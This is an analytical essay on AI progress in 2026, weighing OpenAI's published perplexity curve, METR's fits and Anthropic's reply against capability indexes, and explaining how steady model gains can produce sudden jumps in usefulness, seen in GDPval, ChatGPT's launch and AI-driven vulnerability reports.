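The record gives each base model's log-perplexity on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase, held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures justifies it.

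Pachocki favors this measure, arguing that tracking how fast developers train better compressors is key to understanding how AI advances. OpenAI reports that letting a model write out its reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity. Loss therefore measures what the base model can do without extra thinking time, whereas a benchmark score combines that ability with the gains from thinking longer.

Loss is easier to picture when converted to a probability. Because it is an average of negative logarithms, reversing the calculation gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the token that came next.

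| Loss | Where it comes from | Typical probability of the right token | Bits needed to store a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 1.43 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 1.31 |
| 0.876 | GPT-4.5 | 42% | 1.26 |
| 0.76 | the model that did well in mathematics | 47% | 1.10 |
| 0.69 | inside the range that Pachocki flags as a concern | 50% | 1.00 |

The increase from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds. For a passage of 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, the model at 0.76 gives the true text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does. That ratio is the combined effect of many small reductions in uncertainty, and doesn't mean the model writes correct code three million times more often.

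### METR's two lines

Two days after the release, Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted a hinge to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. In this fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the right token grows by about 2% of its value each year at the older rate and about 17% at the newer one.

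Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose OpenAI had been increasing its pretraining compute fivefold a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend for the industry, and that compute alone produced the old rate. Making the loss fall seven times as fast by adding compute would have taken at least seven fivefold increases a year, or growth of about 78,000-fold, which no company can achieve. Either OpenAI found much better training recipes in 2026, or its pretraining compute had not been growing steadily before then.

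The fast fall in loss is much more certain than the ratio of seven. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The ratio is uncertain mainly because the earlier trend line averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After that, as Mowshowitz points out, it barely moved until GPT-5.2, apart from the much larger GPT-4.5.

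The ratio of the newer rate to the old one depends mostly on how one treats the flat years, so the newer rate of 0.156 a year is worth quoting by itself. Starting the old trend at GPT-4 and ending it at GPT-5.2 gives a slope close to zero, and so a ratio far above ten. Counting only base models that set a record gives a ratio of about four, because the record fell from 0.99 with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 0.876 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 0.039 a year. OpenAI then built o3 and GPT-5.2 on base models with a loss around 0.90, presumably because a model as large as GPT-4.5 costs too much to run. A fit to all 13 models counts this higher loss as slow progress.

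### Thirteen models and one company's code

Only a handful of the 13 models came out after February 2026, and not all 13 come from separate pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same base model. The steep part of the line may rest on only two or three runs. Mowshowitz reads GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as having about the same loss as GPT-4.5. If so, most of the fall came after April, and the date of the hinge depends on how the software weights the small improvements in the spring against the large ones that followed.

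A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have flattened the earlier line. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's loss averages 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 970 tokens and the model using it is equally good, the total is still 910, but the loss per token is 0.938.

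So a 3% difference in token counts would add 0.028 to the loss, which is the whole gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An uncorrected error of that size would hide some of the progress made between 2022 and 2025, and correcting it would lower METR's ratio from seven to between five and six. But OpenAI switched tokenizers in 2024, so the switch can't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

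The choice of test text matters more. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measuring on code, since developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code. A company that doubled the share of code in its training data would lower its loss on code without making the model better at anything else. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the choice of how much code to include as one of the unglamorous ways pretraining may still improve. OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but accepts that it could be.

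Some evidence on this comes from other companies' models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main result hardly changed between them.

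That makes Ord's objection less worrying but doesn't answer it. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and differences in size that large would make losses on any two kinds of text move together. A single company that deliberately shifted towards code could still lower its models' loss on code by several hundredths more than their loss on prose. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

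### Gains that OpenAI had stored up

The most serious objection concerns what the fall in loss implies about the future, not whether the loss fell. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the bend. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That date is close to METR's hinge.

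gw then guesses, from the labels on OpenAI's chart, that GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which would put five or six months between it and Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves enough time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then use the computing capacity it had accumulated in a few larger runs, some of them overlapping. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

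gw's account can be turned into a rough forecast. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. If the model at 0.76 dates from about then, loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years since GPT-4, or 0.043 a year. That is about twice METR's older rate and less than a third of the newer one. Under gw's account, the curve should settle back to something like this once the stored-up gains run out. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki's range of concern begins, would then take nearly a year and a half. At METR's newer rate, it would take less than five months.

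A hinge fit can't distinguish between these possibilities because it has no term for a jump. Several models released in quick succession while a company catches up would look exactly like a change of slope. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased OpenAI model, which is on the chart but which METR left out of its fit, is another step below GPT-6.2, so the fall had not stopped by November. But gw's account allows for several scale-ups in a row, so one more step down hardly counts against it.

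Pachocki's forecast fits gw's reading. OpenAI's post says that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. It would be odd for Pachocki to place the avalanche in 2027 if he thought AI had already begun to transform pretraining research in 2026. A catch-up probably explains a large part of the bend, but we can't tell from the records published so far how much of the newer rate will last.

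More information about inputs would help most. Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute instead of date on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the earlier models' curve, OpenAI simply started using more compute again. If they lie well below it, the training recipe improved, and the size of the gap would show by how much.

### Anthropic's curve

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own losses. Nathan Calvin, a commentator with no inside information, strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contained them. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply to Pachocki.

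Only the slopes of the two companies' losses can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Techkoll reports that METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's post and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

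This is roughly what gw's account would predict, because a company that never stalled has less to catch up on, so its curve should bend less. But the account doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss would have started falling faster in the same year. If it did, something common to both companies, such as new chips, better data or help from AI, probably contributed too. The evidence for a bend at Anthropic is weak, so this is only a minor objection to gw's account.

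The capability indexes don't match the loss curves. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but Anthropic's loss curve bends only faintly. OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply, while its scores show no bend. A single cause acting on both measures in the same way can't produce that pattern.

### Why the indexes show no matching break

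In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI's standard models scored 150.0 on the ECI with GPT-5 in August 2025, 156.2 with GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and 161.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Scores rose by 12.5 points a year before GPT-5.3 Codex and 11.5 points a year after it. If the turning point is instead GPT-5.2, from December 2025, the rate increased from 9.6 to 13.5 points a year, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Neither choice gives a speed-up close to seven times.

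The explanation for the years before 2026 is simple. The table compares four OpenAI models' losses, which oaoage reports from Anthropic's post, with the models' scores on the ECI and on AECI, Anthropic's version of it.

| Model | Release | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
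| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI score rose by 22 points. Almost all of that gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, neither of which affects a base model's loss. Similarly, the three Claude Sonnet models gained ten AECI points at almost the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss alone leaves out much of what makes a model capable.

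But reinforcement learning explains why scores can rise while loss stays flat, not why scores kept their old pace in 2026 while loss fell quickly. GPT-4.5 shows why one might have expected faster gains. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its AECI score was ten points higher, though some of those points came from nine months of other improvements. Even if lower loss accounted for only a quarter of them, loss falling at METR's newer rate of 0.156 a year would add about 14 points a year. That is the entire slope of Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, so scores could have kept their old pace only if everything else that had been raising them had stopped.

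On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a research note on this discrepancy. Techkoll reports that they found no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues had described in their November update. They suggest the discrepancy arises because models differ in how much their work improves when they can write more output tokens before finishing.

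A company can raise its benchmark scores by improving how its models use output tokens, even if its base models hardly change. Both indexes reward this because they don't limit how many tokens a model can use. The note's hypothesis is that the balance between a better base model and better use of output has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

For this to explain 2026, better use of output must have contributed less just as the base models began to improve quickly. The two could plausibly be linked, because researchers and chips are limited, and a company that moves them into pretraining has fewer left for the later stages. METR describes the idea as one possible explanation and says its notes receive less review than its reports.

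One could test this hypothesis by recomputing the index with every model limited to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the trend in OpenAI's scores should then bend in 2026, as the trend in its loss does. The scores should also rise much less between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 than they did in the published index.

Two other explanations could also account for the disagreement. The first is timing, since Epoch AI's September data stop at models released over the summer, and much of the drop in loss came with later models. This explains METR's note less well, because METR wrote it in December. The second is that the indexes may not measure gains well among the strongest models. OpenAI links a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics, and saturated benchmarks can't register an ability to solve open problems. If so, the loss tracked a real gain that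 the indexes missed. These explanations could all be true, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's study estimates how much improvement a loss curve misses. It covers every reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the machine. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its own release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

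Among models whose base models predict text equally well, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (the coefficient on the date), with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov attributes about half of the open-weight models' gains to better pretraining and half to everything else.

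Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so a regression on 19 of them has trouble separating the effect of time from the effect of loss, which widens the interval. Results for one developer's models alone differ more from the headline figure, though 52% stays within their error bars. Open-weight developers may train harder towards well-known benchmarks, which would raise scores at a given loss without adding as much real ability. The sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-time gain from adding reasoning to an ordinary model, which accounted for most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

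Ivanov applies this result to Pachocki's proposal to pace AI development with common limits on loss. If the result holds for closed frontier models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A slowdown of that size might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

According to oaoage, Kaplan also argues that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains and how it formats the test. Kaplan's other argument, in the same account, is that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to make models capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the first problem, a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

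Anthropic proposes to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Mowshowitz would accept loss figures that differ from company to company, because at first the most important thing is how the loss changes from one model to the next within the same family.

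## Why steady gains can look like sudden breakthroughs to users

Most users never see a loss curve or a capability index. They notice whether a model is worth using for their task. That can change abruptly even when models improve steadily, because a model isn't worth using until it fails rarely enough to save more time than it wastes.

### When using a model starts to pay

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Asking a model to do it and checking the answer takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes every failed attempt by hand. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average time in minutes is

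20 + (1 − *p*) × 60

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and asking a model and checking its answer takes 20. If the model fails, the user still has to do the task by hand. At a 30% success rate the task takes 62 minutes on average, so using the model adds 2 minutes. At 40% it takes 56 minutes, so the model saves 4. The break-even success rate is one third, which is the time for asking and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. A steady improvement that passes this rate can therefore take a sensible person from ignoring the model to using it every time.

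Some people check faster than others. Suppose the time they take to ask and check is spread evenly between 15 and 25 minutes, and each release raises the success rate by ten percentage points.

| Success rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who gain by using the model | 0% | 0% | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Average minutes saved per task, over everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

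The fourth release triples the number of people who should use the model, although it improves no more than any other release. The time saved rises more gradually than the number of users, so it shows a less sudden break. The success rate on a long task can also rise faster than the model's reliability on each step, because one wrong step spoils the whole task.

The break-even success rate falls when checking gets easier. If asking and checking took six minutes, the model would save time at any success rate above 10%. A better interface or an automatic test can therefore suddenly make an unchanged model useful.

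In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied the same formula to real work. Experts in 44 occupations compared models' work with a professional's on 220 tasks, without being told which was which. The average task took a professional 404 minutes and reviewing a model's attempt took 109, so the break-even point is about 27%.

| Model | Release | Experts preferred its work | Speed, against a professional working alone |
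|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

The scores of OpenAI's best models rose roughly in a straight line over this period. But trying GPT-4o first would have wasted about an hour per task, while trying GPT-5 first would have saved about 45 minutes.

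These savings come from a formula, and nobody timed professionals working this way. The formula assumes that a professional redoes the task whenever the model's work loses the comparison. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts as acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, so the real break-even point is probably lower. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic.

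### Predictable on average, unpredictable in particular

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, argued that a model's loss falls predictably with scale and that average performance on many tasks loosely follows, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. The paper compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

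Adding three-digit numbers is one example. Models in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that giving partial credit makes this rise look gradual, but partial credit is little use to someone who needs the right total, so a model that gets 8% of sums right is about as useless to them as one that gets 1%.

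Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can type anything into these models, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. AI Dungeon's developers adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject. A model can therefore surprise users with an ability it had all along.

### ChatGPT and the model behind it

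OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) reports that ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months. GPT-3 had taken about two years to reach a million users.

The technology behind ChatGPT was already months old at launch. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company made ChatGPT by further training a GPT-3.5 model that had finished its original training in early 2022. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors, so a trend line through benchmark scores would have shown nothing unusual at launch.

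With ChatGPT, OpenAI changed both the model and how people used it. It trained the model on human ratings of its answers, as it had done for InstructGPT in January 2022, and added example conversations, which the researcher Liam Fedus said had a big positive impact. His colleague John Schulman thought the result was better at working out what people meant. OpenAI also put the model on a free web page, where users could fix a poor answer with a follow-up question. Earlier models had mainly reached developers, who paid to connect them to their own software.

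For the 60-minute task, the training raised the success rate, the chat page cut the time spent asking and retrying, and free access let people find out whether the model was any good without paying. Nobody can cleanly separate these effects, because they arrived together. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI released another GPT-3.5 model trained on human ratings, text-davinci-003, in the same week. It went to developers and caused no comparable rush, which suggests that free access and the chat page mattered more than the training. The comparison is rough, since a product for developers could never have drawn 100 million people.

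OpenAI's staff were surprised as well. Willison (2025) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, telling Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it". They had worked with such models for years and had seen the progress gradually. ChatGPT was the first language model many of the new users had tried, so they saw several years of progress at once.

### Programmers in November 2025

Programmers who already used AI described a similar threshold three years later. The programmer Simon Willison collected their accounts under the label "november-2025-inflection". In January, Willison (2026) described models improving incrementally until they tipped "across an invisible capability line", after which many harder programming problems became possible. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul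 Ford, who used to run a software firm, wrote in the New York Times about using AI to clean up a friend's large data set, a job his firm would once have charged $350,000 for.

Claude Opus 4.5 comes up most often in these accounts. Its ECI score was about four points below Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, but its time horizon was ahead of the long-run trend. A general index can easily fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold in one kind of work. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, which are closer to these programmers' work.

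Their accounts are useful evidence that something changed, but poor evidence of how much. People who noticed nothing had little reason to write about it, and Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. The tools had also changed along with the models, and we can't tell from these accounts how much of the improvement came from each. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, could compress the record of its earlier work and so continue long jobs that would previously have failed.

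### Software flaws before and after Claude Mythos

Counts of software vulnerabilities don't depend on anyone's impressions. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each reported one an ID number. The table shows averages of the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Period | CVEs published per month | Of which high or critical severity |
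|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,980 | 1,630 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,870 | 2,290 |
| April to June 2026 | 6,760 | 3,310 |
| July to September 2026 | 12,310 | 6,740 |
| October and November 2026 | 17,110 | 8,240 |

Unlike most AI trends, this series has a forecast with an interval from before the rise. In February, the security organisation FIRST predicted 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The count had reached 109,348 by 5 December. If December matches November, the year will end at about 123,000, above the top of the interval.

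Forecasters who could already see the rise underestimated it too. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised the forecast for November from 3,520 to 5,593, but the actual figure was 17,223.

The monthly count of flaws had already risen from 4,417 in February to 5,923 in March when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic had already been using the model to find flaws, which may explain part of the early rise. Poleg (2026), in *Data Dashboard*, finds that serious flaws at twenty large vendors were already rising in February. From April to October the total grew by about 20% a month, which looks more like a steep, lasting climb than a single jump. Mythos Preview was only slightly above the industry's trend line on the ECI.

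The experience of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, fits the threshold account well. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's rewards for reporting flaws on 1 February because it was swamped with AI-written junk. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on his blog, the junk stopped being a problem from March. Reports came in at about double the 2025 rate, and nearly all were written with AI, but 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly higher than before the AI-written junk began.

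If checking a report takes an hour and one in fifty is real, maintainers spend 50 hours for each real flaw they confirm. If 15% are real, they spend under seven. The share can be much higher when someone filters the findings first. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed 1,587 of the 1,752 serious findings they checked, or 91%.

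The Linux kernel's maintainers saw the same change at about the same time. One of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, could not explain it. *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026) quotes an interview in which he suggested that either many tools had improved a lot or people had started looking.

The counts don't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws, and that much effort would have raised the count somewhat even with an older model. Epoch AI (2026) is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the increase, but says greater interest in looking for flaws may also explain part of it.

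A change in reporting alone can also break a trend. In February 2024 the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes. This raised the CVE totals for 2024 and 2025 without any new method of finding bugs.

The monthly figures also count flaws by when their records were published, not when they were found. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of only 629 that had been fixed, according to its disclosure dashboard. The number of published records could therefore keep rising for months after discovery slows. A developer of the software HAProxy, commenting on Stenberg's post, expected fewer bug reports once projects had cleared their backlog of old flaws, some more than ten years old. If that is right, the count will fall back even if the models keep improving.

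### Discoveries outside security

If models had crossed a general threshold of usefulness for discovery, the effect should appear in other fields too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in slope around January 2026 in public records from security, mathematics and algorithms. METR calls its observations very loose, and AI agents collected the data.

Security flaws were being published much faster. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 published flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, 18 of them confirmed as AI discoveries. Microsoft was publishing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, although it credited AI in only 1.3% of its records. The number of flaws that attackers had used grew much more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck counted 10% more of these in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months,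 while all published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers may first use a flaw months or years after it is published, so this gap may still close.

The evidence from mathematics was weaker. Monthly combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found in June that arXiv papers didn't seem to contain more results than before, and that output per author had grown mostly because teams were larger.

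Progress on lists of famous open problems is harder to inflate. Mathematicians settled 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year, and METR counted three more in the following months, two of them solved with AI. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, which settled one of the 18 problems on Smale's 1998 list. METR considers the solutions found with AI some, but weak, evidence of a speed-up.

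METR found no clear change in seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of that gain came from AI. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, which made up a small share of the progress.

A simple threshold account doesn't easily explain this result. A computer can quickly check whether an algorithm is faster, so a model should be useful there too, even at a low success rate. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI in these fields, that the problems may be harder for AI, or that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. It's also possible that experts had already worked for years to improve these few records, while most software had never been thoroughly searched for flaws.

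### Revenue

Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is hard to game. He argues that companies pay more only if they expect AI to do something useful for them. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

The rising growth rate is partly arithmetic. Suppose one company earns 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns 10 and grows tenfold.

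| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger company | 100 | 350 | 1,225 | 4,288 |
| Smaller company | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 110 | 450 | 2,225 | 14,288 |
| Growth of the total | | 4.1-fold | 4.9-fold | 6.4-fold |

Neither company's growth sped up, but total growth did, because the faster-growing company made up more of the total each year. These growth rates are close to those that Todd gives for OpenAI and Anthropic. An analyst looking for a break should therefore look at each company separately. Anthropic's own growth did speed up in early 2026, when its revenue roughly tripled in three months, an annual rate of 81-fold compared with its usual tenfold. Todd doubted that this could last, because Anthropic would run out of computing power to sell.

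### Is a break in usefulness a real break?

Someone who runs a software project could fairly object to calling any of this an illusion. They care most about the number of serious flaws reported each month, which has more than quadrupled. An index is no truer a measure of progress, because the spacing of its scores is also a choice. If the useful output of AI departs from its trend, planners have to respond, whether or not anything unusual happened to the models.

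That argument is right about the consequences, but a sudden jump in usefulness supports a different forecast than faster model improvement does. In the 60-minute example, the model can never save more than 40 minutes, because asking and checking always take 20. Once most people have adopted it, the gains on that task slow down. If models had started improving faster, they would also reach the next thresholds, on longer and harder tasks, sooner. Someone who mistakes a jump in usefulness for faster improvement will expect every later threshold too early.

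A weakness of the threshold account is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. If usefulness jumps, a model crossed a threshold, and if it doesn't, the threshold is still ahead. To count as evidence, the threshold has to come from a separate measurement, such as the 27% in GDPval, which depends only on how long people take to do the work and to review it.

### Testing for a break in usefulness

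An analyst should choose the outcome, the earlier period and the forecast interval before the release, as they would for a benchmark. FIRST did this in its forecast of CVEs. Choosing afterwards is even riskier here than with benchmarks because there are far more outcomes to pick from. After seeing METR's results, an analyst would report a dramatic break if they picked vulnerabilities but none if they picked chess programs.

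The most direct way to separate capability from adoption is to run an older and a newer model on the same software with the same budget and compare how many confirmed flaws each finds. If the older model finds nearly as many, Kroah-Hartman's second explanation is right and people just hadn't been looking. It would also help to compare projects that received early access to Mythos Preview with similar projects that didn't, provided both groups report flaws the same way.

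Where nobody can run such a test, it helps to split the total into the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Stenberg wrote in May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. The total alone would not show that the share that proved real was about the same as in 2024, so nearly all the growth in real reports came from the number submitted. Better models contributed to that growth, along with wider adoption, by making detailed, plausible reports much easier to produce.

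An analyst who has measured the threshold at which gains start to matter to users can forecast when a steady trend will reach it. On the GDPval tasks, a straight line from GPT-4o's 12.5% to GPT-5's 39.0% crosses the 27% break-even threshold in January 2025. That calculation uses hindsight because it needs GPT-5's score. But anyone who has timed how long people take to check a model's work can extend the trend in today's scores to predict the date before any model crosses the threshold.
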